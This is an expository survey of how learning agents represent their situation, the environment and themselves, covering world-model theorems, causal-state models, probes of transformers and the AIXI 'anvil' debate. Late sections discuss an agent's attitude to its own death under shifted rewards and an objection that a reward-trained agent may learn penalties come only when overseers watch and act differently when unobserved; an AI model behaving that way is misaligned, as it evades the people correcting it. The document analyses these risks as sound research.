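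*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives an example with even less memory. An agent runs a service station and chooses between slow service, which is free, and fast service, which costs $0.50 per time step. Each customer pays $1, and new customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, so it can't predict arrivals accurately. But the best policy is to always provide fast service, which requires no memory. In simulations, the learning agent eventually discovered that its choices affected later arrivals, and it increased its earnings.

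When a state retains too little, what the agent should infer from it can also depend on the agent's own policy, which bears on self-models. An agent can interpret a belief of 0.85 without knowing what policy produced it. But suppose its state is only "the latest growl came from the left". If the agent has just listened, the tiger is probably on the left. If it has just opened a door, the growl is random and tells it nothing. So how much the agent should infer from this state depends on how often it opens doors. Sinha and Mahajan describe the same effect in Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns the value of each action by trial and error. If the agent state is not an information state, the values that the agent eventually learns depend on the policy it followed while learning.

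### The agent's record of its own computations

A learning agent must remember more than its current situation. Lu and colleagues call the three parts of their agent state situational, epistemic and algorithmic. In the tiger problem, the difference between the number of growls heard on the left and on the right would belong to the situational state. If the agent had to learn how reliable its hearing was, its estimate would belong to the epistemic state. A random number used to choose between equally good actions would belong to the algorithmic state.

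An agent usually cannot keep everything useful for prediction in its epistemic state. If it knows that it faces one of K arcade games, it can record which one in log₂ K bits. But a robot that might work in any physical setting would need far more information to identify its environment than it could store. Lu and colleagues therefore have the designer choose a simpler target, such as the value of each action, and the agent retains mainly what helps it estimate that target.

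Lu and colleagues illustrate the algorithmic state with a game-playing agent that keeps a score for each action, multiplies every score by 0.9 at each step, and adds 1 to the score of the action it has just taken. When it experiments, it favours actions with low scores, which are those it hasn't tried recently. Dong and colleagues describe the algorithmic state as a place for information unrelated to the environment, such as a reading from the agent's internal clock. But in the row of coloured cells, an agent that never makes a mistake can work out exactly where it is from the time alone. Whether data concern only the agent's computation therefore depends partly on the environment.

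This design doesn't treat the algorithmic state as part of the world, because the environment function depends only on the history of actions and observations. This works for an arcade game, which cannot read the agent's memory. But if an opponent could read the random number that determines the agent's next move, the opponent's response would depend on a variable that the environment function leaves out.

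### Does a competent agent need a world-model?

The five-state controller acts optimally in the tiger problem without containing the sensor's reliability, the rewards or any prediction. Kaelbling and colleagues needed a model to design it, but it runs without one. Some researchers have concluded that intelligent agents in general don't need models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the best-known version of this view. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise from agents that sense and act without learning explicit representations of the world.

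A common argument on the other side is that an agent must predict the results of its possible actions to achieve goals reliably. *World model*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, makes this argument and adds that any useful definition of a world model must allow the model to be partly wrong, because an agent can't contain a perfect copy of its world.

People also often cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to actions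 as a model of the system, but the mapping could assign the same action to every state. For example, if a lamp stays lit as long as nobody touches the switch, a device that never touches the switch regulates the lamp perfectly without containing any information about the lamp.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent observes the state completely. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other. Its policy maps a history and a goal to an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance,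 where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the probability that a given action takes the environment from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, if P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 100 sub-goals, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,000. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals.

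The proof works by offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. The agent must push the door 100 times, and it can aim for at most r openings or for more than r. A competent agent will aim for more than r if r is 50, and for at most r if r is 90. As r rises, the agent will switch goals near 70, and its actions will show the switch. Someone who knows nothing about the door can therefore learn how often it opens by watching the agent.

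Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents trained with increasing amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's conclusion therefore seems to hold for some agents that are competent only on average, but the evidence comes from one small, fully observed environment.

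The theorem doesn't apply to every competent agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it can reach in a single step, even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The theorem also doesn't cover the tiger controller, which has a single task in an environment it can't fully observe. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden states to be equally flexible. Brooks's view could therefore be correct for agents with simple or narrow tasks. It could also be partly correct for general agents, because the theorem shows only that the agent's policy as a whole contains a model, not that the agent has a separate representation or uses one to plan.

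The recovered model can also miss rare events. If a transition happens once in a million attempts, the error bound for an agent with 100 sub-goals and a 10% failure rate is about 150 times the transition's probability. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about that transition.

The procedure recovers a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The model does not describe how the agent chooses its actions, what program it runs or how its processor works. A designer could include some facts about the agent's body in the environment's state, such as its battery charge, and the theorem would then cover them. It could not cover permanent damage to the processor, because it assumes that the agent can always reach any state from any other.

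## Modelling the environment, the agent, or the two together

The model that Richens and colleagues recover predicts the environment from the agent's actions. A model could instead predict the agent's actions from its observations, as an engineer's model of a thermostat does, or predict the whole sequence of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together. Baltieri and colleagues define all three kinds of model and compare their sizes. A model of the agent and environment together can need far fewer states than a model of the environment alone, because it can ignore actions the agent never takes.

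### Grouping histories by what they predict

The three kinds of model differ in what they predict and in what they take as given:

- An **environment model** predicts future observations, given any sequence of future actions.
- An **agent model** predicts future actions, given any sequence of future observations.
- A **joint model** predicts future actions and observations together, given only the history.

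Each task provides a way to sort histories into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if they lead to exactly the same predictions. Baltieri and colleagues call these groups **causal states**, a term from computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information. For the environment model, histories h and h′ are in the same causal state if, for every possible sequence of future actions:

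Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′)

The definition of the agent model swaps actions and observations. For the joint model, the two histories must give the same Pr(future actions and observations | h).

A model that stores only the current causal state keeps everything in the history that is useful for its task, and nothing else. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove in *AI in a vat* that it is the smallest environment model whose state contains information only about the past. Merging states that give the same predictions reduces any larger model of this kind to it. Belief states reduce in the same way. If part of the environment never affects any observation, two agents could have different beliefs about that part and still be in the same causal state.

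Causal states of the environment are closely related to predictive state representations, which consist of predictions about "tests". *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) defines a test as a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "push the door, then see it open". The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions. In a table of these predictions with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, two histories are in the same causal state exactly when their rows are identical.

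The table is infinite, but an agent may need only a few of its columns. A predictive state representation stores the probabilities of a small set of "core tests" and calculates the probability of any other test as a weighted sum of these. Singh and colleagues prove that an environment with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests, even if the table has infinitely many different rows. Three core tests are enough for some environments that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. This is possible because the weights can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model.

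### The reset-and-hold example

Baltieri and colleagues illustrate the three models with an environment that contains a single hidden bit. The agent has two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, a sensor reports the bit, and we assume here that it is wrong 10% of the time.

Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. If the agent resets the bit and then holds it, and every reading is 1, its belief that the bit is 1 rises as follows:

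- after the reset: 9/10 = 0.9
- after one hold: 81/82 ≈ 0.988
- after two holds: 729/730 ≈ 0.9986

If the agent's belief is p, the probability that another hold will give a reading of 1 is 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.82 for the first belief in the list, 0.890 for the second and 0.899 for the third. The three histories lead to different predictions, so they are in different causal states, and each further reading of 1 leads to a new causal state. An exact environment model therefore needs infinitely many states, although the environment has only two.

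This doesn't mean the agent needs infinitely many variables. As in the tiger problem, it could just count how many more 1s than 0s it has seen since the last reset, though the count would have no upper limit. A predictive state representation needs only two core tests, "hold, then read 1" and "hold, then read 0". The predictions also soon become almost identical, so merging most of the states would introduce only small errors.

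Suppose a simple controller chooses the actions. It resets the bit and then holds it once. If the reading after this hold is 0, the controller resets the bit again. If the reading is 1, it holds once more and then resets the bit regardless of the next reading. The controller has three modes, "reset", "first hold" and "second hold". The table shows several of the situations it can reach.

| Readings since the last reset | Belief that the bit is 1 | Controller's next action | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
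|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | first hold | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.1 | first hold | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | 0.988 | second hold | 0.89 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | second hold | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | reset | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0.012 | reset | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9986 | reset | 0.5 |

The environment model puts "0, 1" and "1, 0" in the same state because both leave the agent with a belief of 0.5. The joint model separates them because the controller is about to hold in one case and reset in the other. The agent model puts "1" and "0" in the same state because the controller is in the same mode after both, and its later actions depend only on that mode and later readings. The joint model separates these because it must also predict the readings. But the joint model merges the last three rows, which the environment model keeps apart, because the controller is about to reset the bit and the old evidence about it no longer matters.

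The joint model therefore has five states, one for each of the first four rows and one for "about to reset". The agent model has three, one for each mode. In general, adding or multiplying the sizes of the other two models doesn't give the size of the joint model. Baltieri and colleagues show that the product is an upper limit if the environment's and agent's causal states together are enough to predict the joint future. In this example the limit is infinite, so it doesn't explain why the joint model is so small.

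### Leaving out what the agent never does

The environment model is infinite because it must predict what would happen after any number of holds, but the controller never holds more than twice in a row. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a **support-restricted** environment model, which makes ordinary predictions only for actions that have positive probability under the agent's policy, given the history. For any other action, it returns a failure symbol and enters a "sink" state, where it returns that symbol forever.

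They prove that this restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. The joint model supplies the probability of each pair of action a and observation o after a history h. Dividing this by the probability of the action gives the restricted model's prediction:

Pr(o | a, h) = Pr(a, o | h) / Pr(a | h)

If two histories have the same joint predictions, this formula gives the same result for both, and the policy rules out the same actions after both. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the restricted model can merge any histories that the joint model merges. The only state it adds is the sink. In the reset-and-hold example, the restricted model has six states, the joint model's five plus the sink.

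The restricted model is smaller than the full environment model only if the policy rules some actions out completely. If the controller had a small chance of holding again each time it was due to reset, long runs of holds would be rare but possible, and both the restricted model and the joint model would need infinitely many states. Many learning agents explore by occasionally trying every action, so restricting an exact model to their behaviour would not make it smaller.

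A smaller model also can't be used to answer some questions that matter for decisions. After the readings "1, 1, 1", the controller resets. If it held instead, the next reading would be 1 with probability 0.90, compared with 0.11 if it held after "0, 0". The joint model puts these two histories in the same state, so it can't be used to tell them apart. This is acceptable to an engineer who only wants to predict what the machine will do, but not for an agent deciding whether to hold or reset, because the agent needs to compare an action it will take with one it won't. Bayesian agents that predict their own actions face a similar difficulty.

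The five-state joint model would also fail if a technician changed the controller to hold a third time. It would assign zero probability to what happened next, and its states would not contain the evidence needed to correct the prediction. The environment model would still work, because it doesn't depend on a particular controller. Changes to the agent are therefore more likely to break a model that includes the agent's policy than one that leaves the agent out.

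Not all self-models have this weakness, though. The joint model includes only the behaviour of one fixed policy. It has no variable for the controller's code or circuits and assigns no probability to other controllers. A joint model that covered several possible controllers could learn which one was running, but would usually need more states.

According to Baltieri and colleagues, an agent that learns only from its own experience may acquire a compact model of its interaction with the environment, rather than a model of how the environment would respond to arbitrary actions. Researchers who find a small, accurate predictive state inside such an agent's trained network therefore can't conclude that the agent could predict the results of behaving differently.

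### A network that uses its actions without recording them

A network might predict the effects of its actions without keeping any record of having acted. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, looked for this in a small recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward from one time step to the next. The network had 192 units and predicted a signal with four channels, each a mixture of two sine waves and some noise. Once Ye introduced actions, each action shifted one of the four channels by twice the action's value. The experiment had six stages:

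| Stage | What Ye introduced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Prediction without actions | 5 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's state |
| Causal loop | Actions calculated from the network's state | After Ye disconnected the actions, prediction recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, against 57.2% for a control network with random actions |
| Readability | A test for a record of recent action | The test detected 12.3% of the periods just after action |
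| Action trace | A fading record of recent actions as an extra input | Detection rose to 56.5% |
| Delayed action training | Training of the action rule after perception had settled | Detection rose to 66.3% |
| Measurement | Two predictors, only one of which received the action | The predictor that received the action had a much smaller error |

Ye measured the benefit of knowing the action as **agency gain**, the squared error of the predictor without the action minus the squared error of the predictor with it. Across five runs, knowing the action reduced the error by an average of 84.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Ye notes that this figure depends on how large the actions are compared with the signal. A large reduction also doesn't require the network to have a sensible policy, since the reduction was 98.8% when the actions were random.

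When Ye trained the network's actions directly to increase agency gain, the action became almost constant and the gain fell to about zero. A predictor can learn the effect of a constant action without being told what the action is. More generally, agency gain measures only what knowing the action adds to the other information a predictor has. In the reset-and-hold example, an ideal joint model would have no agency gain, because the history already determines what the controller will do next.

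The third stage produced what Ye calls the "encoding gap". The network acted in bursts. For 50 steps after each burst, Ye used a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to try to read from the network's internal state whether it had recently acted. The probe detected only 12.3% of these steps, even though Ye had trained the network specifically to represent that it had recently acted. A more complex probe detected only 1.4%. Ye concludes that a network can use its own action in prediction without storing "I acted" in a form that a probe can read.

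The theory of causal states makes this plausible. Once an action has stopped affecting the signal, a model that predicts only the signal doesn't need to store the action. But Ye's evidence for the gap is limited. In the readability stage, the actions were random and came from outside the network, which received only the signal. In the measurement stage, Ye supplied the action directly to one of the predictors. The evidence that the network used its actions and the evidence that it didn't record them therefore come partly from different set-ups. The improvement in the fourth stage is unsurprising, because the extra input already contained most of the answer. Apart from a comparison of ways to choose actions, Ye reports a single representative run for each result.

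In a related experiment, Ye trained networks to represent whether they were currently acting. One network's actions came from its own state, while a control network received random actions with similar statistics. Both did so with over 90% accuracy. After Ye removed the training signal for this task, the first network's accuracy was 94.9%, but the control's fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye infers that a network maintains a representation of itself only if the representation helps it predict. However, Ye had also frozen the networks' weights at this point. Removing a training signal cannot affect a network whose weights are frozen, so something else must have caused the control's accuracy to fall.

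Other networks do store information about their own actions in readable form. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no explicit world-model. For each square of the board, linear probes could read from the network's state whether the agent would step there later and from which direction, and which way it would next push a box off the square. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board. Altering the stored plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly.

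The two experiments are compatible. Predicting its future moves helps the Sokoban agent choose its next one, whereas Ye's network had little use for representing actions whose effects were over. A network may therefore represent its own actions when its task requires that, without having a general model of itself. The Sokoban result also goes beyond what Baltieri and colleagues' agent model requires. That model could belong to an outside observer, but the Sokoban agent's predictions of its own actions are inside the agent and affect what it does.

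### Belief states inside transformers

Most experiments on learned predictive states use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. When something other than the transformer produces the text, there are no actions to account for, and a belief state concerns the hidden state of the process that produces it.

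*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) provided early evidence that transformers learn such belief states. It examined small transformers trained on sequences from artificial processes whose correct belief states are known. A linear map from the networks' internal activity recovered those belief states, including the fractal pattern they form.

More recent work shows that transformers can track several hidden processes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. A representation of every combination of hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, but one that tracked each process separately would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. Shai and colleagues then randomised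 some tokens, which made beliefs about the processes depend on one another. Tracking the processes separately now lost information, but the networks still learned to do this first. In the noisier cases, they later added dimensions gradually and improved their predictions.

Artificial sequences are much simpler than ordinary language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a more realistic case. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions. The direction was a hidden variable that, after each token, had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the documents alone.

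A linear probe of this transformer accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal beliefs about the hidden variable (R² = 0.49). It identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced and 12.5% for random guessing. Another transformer, trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, scored almost as well on the same documents (R² = 0.41). Most of the result therefore seems to come from recognising the current direction in the text, with a smaller part coming from knowledge of how the variable moves.

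Ordinary pretrained language models also form beliefs as they read. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers from a normal distribution, and the model's internal activity came to represent the distribution's mean and spread. When the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean, but they also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct spread. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) found that beliefs also follow structured paths when models read stories. Linear probes could decode these paths, and changing the internal activity altered them in partly predictable ways.

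However, training a transformer to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that it will learn a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the history into its latest internal state. They prove that this state must be a belief state if it is enough to predict the next token and, together with that token, enough to predict the network's next internal state. These two conditions resemble Sinha and Mahajan's definition of an information state. When Teoh and colleagues trained transformers to meet both, the networks represented the past more compactly and did better on several tests of planning and reasoning.

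Language models can also fail at simple tasks that require tracking a state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers can be unreliable even when the state is finite and deterministic. In one example, Gemini 3 Thinking, an earlier Google model, chose a target in a guessing game but then failed to use it, although the target was still in the text it was reading. Probes may therefore find an accurate belief state for one variable in a network that loses track of another.

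These experiments on transformers mainly test for knowledge of the process that generated a text or a list of numbers, which corresponds to an environment model. Baltieri and colleagues suggest using similar methods to look for states that predict a network's own behaviour, or its interaction with its environment. This could matter for language models that act as agents, because their input includes their own earlier outputs. To tell the three kinds of model apart, researchers would have to test predictions about actions the agent would not normally take, since an environment model and a joint model can make the same predictions for every action it does take.

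## Agents that leave themselves out of the world they model

AIXI, the idealised learning agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, plans using only models of its environment, so its world-model doesn't describe how it chooses its own actions. Much of the debate over whether an agent can safely leave itself out of its world-model is about AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Roughly speaking, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. In the definition given in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), each environment ν assigns a probability ν(e | h, a) to the next percept e after history h and action a. AIXI gives each environment a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

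Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Suppose a 10-bit program describes a room that gives a reward on every visit, and a 14-bit program describes a room that gives a reward on the first nine visits and then stops. (Real programs would be much longer.) The first program starts with 16 times the weight of the second. Both predict the first nine rewards correctly, so the ratio stays at 16 to 1 until the tenth visit, when one makes a wrong prediction and its weight falls to zero.

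AIXI predicts its next percept by averaging over all the environments:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here w_ν(h) is the weight of ν after AIXI has updated it on the history by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, AIXI plans ahead to some final step m. In the form that Wyeth and Hutter use, it takes the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in:

max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

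AIXI considers each action it could take now and each percept that might follow. For each of those percepts, it considers its best next action, and so on until step m. The value of an action now therefore depends on the actions AIXI expects to take later.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted as above, though some may do better in a particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). No computer can run AIXI, so researchers also discuss AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time.

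### What no hypothesis can describe

One of AIXI's environments might simulate a laboratory down to the circuits of every computer in it, and correctly predict what a camera will show when someone removes a memory chip. But every environment takes a history and an action and returns only probabilities for the next percept, so it can't return a different history or a different rule for choosing actions.

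The planning formula assumes that at every later step AIXI has its complete and correct history and takes the best action. No hypothesis in AIXI's class can describe a future in which AIXI misremembers today's percepts, or in which a technician has rewritten its policy. Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* traces the problem to the same assumption, which AIXI makes even if something will predictably destroy or change the machine that runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, object specifically to assuming perfect memory, because a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can modify it. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it cannot be one of its own hypotheses, which are all computable.

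### The anvil argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can represent an outside event that changes its own computation. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops this argument as a dialogue between Rob, a critic of AIXI, and Xia, a fictional defender of it.

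Xia suggests fitting the agent with a scanner that moves over its transistors and reports their states as percepts. The agent could then learn about its own hardware as it learns about anything else. Rob agrees that it could learn to predict the scanner's readings, but says that whatever they were, it would still plan as if its later actions would follow from its present memories. Xia asks what the agent would expect after the anvil fell, and Rob says this depends on its past experience. If grit on the lens had sometimes blurred its view, it might expect to see better once the camera was gone.

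A numerical example shows how this mistake could reduce an agent's reward. A robot can go through a hot room for a reward of 10 or take a detour for a reward of 8. It then has a job to do for a further reward of 100. The heat has a 30% chance of destroying the robot's memory, which would prevent it from doing the job.

| | Hot room | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that ignores the risk | 10 + 100 = 110 | 8 + 100 = 108 | Hot room |
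| Robot that counts the risk | 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 | 8 + 100 = 108 | Detour |

The first robot goes through the hot room to gain 2, but on average it earns 28 less than it would have on the detour. It may understand heat well enough to predict what would happen to a wax candle in the same room, but it wrongly assumes that its own memory will be intact afterwards.

### Death as lost probability

The example doesn't yet show that the robot needs a self-model. To choose correctly, it only has to believe that the hot room has a 30% chance of ending all reward, which is a belief about percepts. A program can easily generate an environment in which the reward stays at zero forever after some event. If AIXI gave enough weight to such environments, it would take the detour.

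Martin and colleagues show that AIXI doesn't even need a special percept for death. Some of the programs it considers run forever without producing any more output, so the probabilities that an environment assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

After the hot room, the probabilities of the robot's possible percepts add up to 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is its chance of death. A percept that never arrives brings no reward, so the hot room is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, as before. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent always treats missing probability exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero. If death means the end of all percepts, AIXI can conclude that it will die, contrary to Rob's claim in the dialogue.

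Because death always counts as zero, the agent's attitude to it depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Suppose the robot receives one reward for its route and one for the job, and the designer subtracts 200 from each. The hot room is now worth −190 + 0.7 × (−100) = −260, and the detour −192 − 100 = −292. The robot therefore prefers the hot room, although shifting every reward by the same amount would not affect its choice if the probabilities added up to 1. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safeguard, by designing an agent to destroy itself once it is capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

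Surviving also lowers AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the hot room is harmless and that it kills 30% of the time. If the robot has to go through the room eight times and survives, the probability it gives to the room being deadly falls to about 5%. That is low enough for it to choose the hot room freely, even if the true risk is 30%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero over time whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff, for example, gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

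This is correct Bayesian reasoning, since survival is more likely if the room is harmless. But the agent can't learn from the one event that would correct it. An agent with a self-model would have the same problem if its only evidence were its own survival, but it could also learn from what happened to similar machines. Rob makes this point about people, who see others die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about themselves. He argues that AIXI can't do this because it doesn't regard itself as one of the agents it observes.

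*The Problem with AIXI* also argues that a program that produces all of the agent's past percepts and then stops forever is longer than some program that produces the same percepts and continues, just as the 14-bit program was longer than the 10-bit one. AIXI should therefore give little weight to the idea that an anvil will end its experience. Xia replies that AIXI, having seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, would readily predict 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Rob answers that an agent's experiences before it jumps off a cliff are unlikely to form such a regular countdown.

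Rob's answer is plausible, but it is an unproven guess about which programs are short. In the comments on his essay, Bensinger accepts that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually acquired one. He also argues that a program that halts is a poor description of death, because it describes the whole world ending rather than continuing without the agent. The difference matters if the agent's goals concern what happens in the world after its death, but not if it cares only about its own rewards.

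### Acting later on an altered memory

The anvil argument is stronger for damage that the agent survives. Suppose the robot has to open a safe and has memorised the code. This time the heat doesn't stop the robot, but it has a 30% chance of erasing the code from the robot's memory, and without the code the robot gets no reward for the job. Before setting out, the robot can write the code on paper, for a penalty of 1. We assume that it would find and read the note afterwards.

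| Plan | True expected reward | Estimate if the robot expects no damage | Estimate if the robot expects a 30% chance that all reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot room, no note | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Hot room, with note | 109 | 109 | 79 |
| Detour | 108 | 108 | 108 |

The best plan is to write the note and take the hot room. A dualistic robot that expects no damage assumes it will remember what it knows, so it takes the hot room without writing a note and earns 80 on average. A dualistic robot that treats the damage as death takes the detour and earns 108. To find the best plan, a robot has to consider that it may forget something it knows now and still have to choose actions afterward.

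A dualistic agent could get the right numbers from a more contrived hypothesis, in which the heat sometimes causes another machine to take control of the robot's body, and this machine doesn't know the code but reads any note it finds. AIXI's hypothesis class contains environments that ignore the agent's actions from some point on. But AIXI would need to give this hypothesis enough weight before the damage occurred, and other kinds of damage would need other hypotheses. A robot whose world-model includes its memory could reach the same conclusion from two ordinary facts, that heat erases a certain kind of chip and that its copy of the code is on one.

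The same difficulty arises if a technician replaces the robot's policy with one that opens safes at random. The robot's later actions will then differ from those in its plan. A dualistic robot can represent the safes failing to open, or its arm not moving as commanded, but it can't represent its own policy choosing safes at random.

### Learning by watching oneself

Hutter reportedly thinks that the anvil problem won't matter in practice. An agent that writes on paper can see its hand holding the pen and can read the words. From many such observations, it would learn to model its body and most of its hardware as parts of the environment. He has also reportedly pointed out that people have long believed in immaterial souls and have mostly stayed alive anyway.

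A commenter on Bensinger's essay, itaibn0, offers a case that supports this view. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share all their data. Whenever one breaks, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. It could reasonably infer that losing every machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere, and avoid this for the sake of its rewards. However, itaibn0 excludes cases in which someone cuts the cables between the machines, which would split the agent into several agents with different memories. It is less clear what AIXI could learn about that.

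The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because people don't rely on their beliefs alone to stay safe. Pain stops many dangerous experiments early. Another commenter, Cyan, says that without parental supervision, Cyan's own children would long ago have been maimed or killed by mistakes like dropping an anvil on their heads.

Even if AIXI has a detailed model of its own body, its planning formula still assumes that it will always have its full history and take the best action. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the agent's processor, making it raise the wrong arm. In the usual extension of AIXI to actions it would not have chosen, the agent accepts this as its own action and learns nothing about how magnets affect processors. An Alignment Forum post mentions a proposal to change how AIXI treats such actions.

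Under the proposal, the agent instead works out which arm it would have raised, compares this with what its camera shows, and attributes the difference to the environment. After enough harmless tampering, it could infer that an anvil would interfere with its actions permanently. This is a promising answer to the original anvil problem. But the agent works out its past choices from remembered percepts, and the proposal assumes these are correct, so it doesn't help the robot that loses the code to the safe.

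AIXI is also not guaranteed, in general, to learn what it needs to know. It measures the length of programs in some reference language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of language that make it misbehave drastically. Even with a reasonable choice, its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the actions it takes, and a careful agent takes few actions that damage its memory. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Hutter and colleagues, accepts that AIXI can't consider itself embedded in its environment.

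### Protecting the agent with rewards

Xia next proposes leaving AIXI's beliefs alone and training it to avoid danger. A person with a reward button could lower the reward a little as the agent began to lift the anvil, and raise it as the agent moved away from a volcano. The agent would then avoid both dangers without having to understand what damage is.

This can work for dangers that the trainer understands. In the first version of the hot room, any penalty above 2 makes a robot that ignores the risk choose the detour. But the same penalty may be wrong for another choice. If the reward in the hot room were 20 instead of 10, a robot with a penalty of 3 would value going in at 117 and do so, although the true value would be only 90. A penalty of 30 gives the right answer in both cases, because it equals the expected loss of 0.3 × 100. If the later job were worth 1,000, the penalty would have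 to be 300. The designer therefore has to calculate how the heat affects the robot's memory and how much the robot needs that memory. The robot behaves well because its designer has a model of it.

Rob raises further objections. The agent learns to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, so it won't avoid a threat they fail to notice. Small penalties near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and the agent might jump to find out. A penalty large enough to prevent this might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could ever earn, and avoiding it could then dominate the agent's behaviour. The agent may also notice that penalties come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

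Xia also suggests a period of supervised training in which engineers make small, safe changes to the hardware. For example, they might attach a magnet to one fuse and let the agent see that its right arm slows down. This training would teach the agent a lot about its motors and sensors. It would work less well for memory because, as Rob points out, tampering may make the agent forget that the tampering happened. Engineers could penalise the agent for merely approaching its memory chips, but they would again have to anticipate the danger.

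Training may still be useful despite these objections. A robot that works in one factory faces a limited set of hazards, and its designers may be able to list nearly all of them. The case for a self-model is stronger for an agent that has to deal with hazards nobody has foreseen, or judge whether changes to its own hardware would be improvements.

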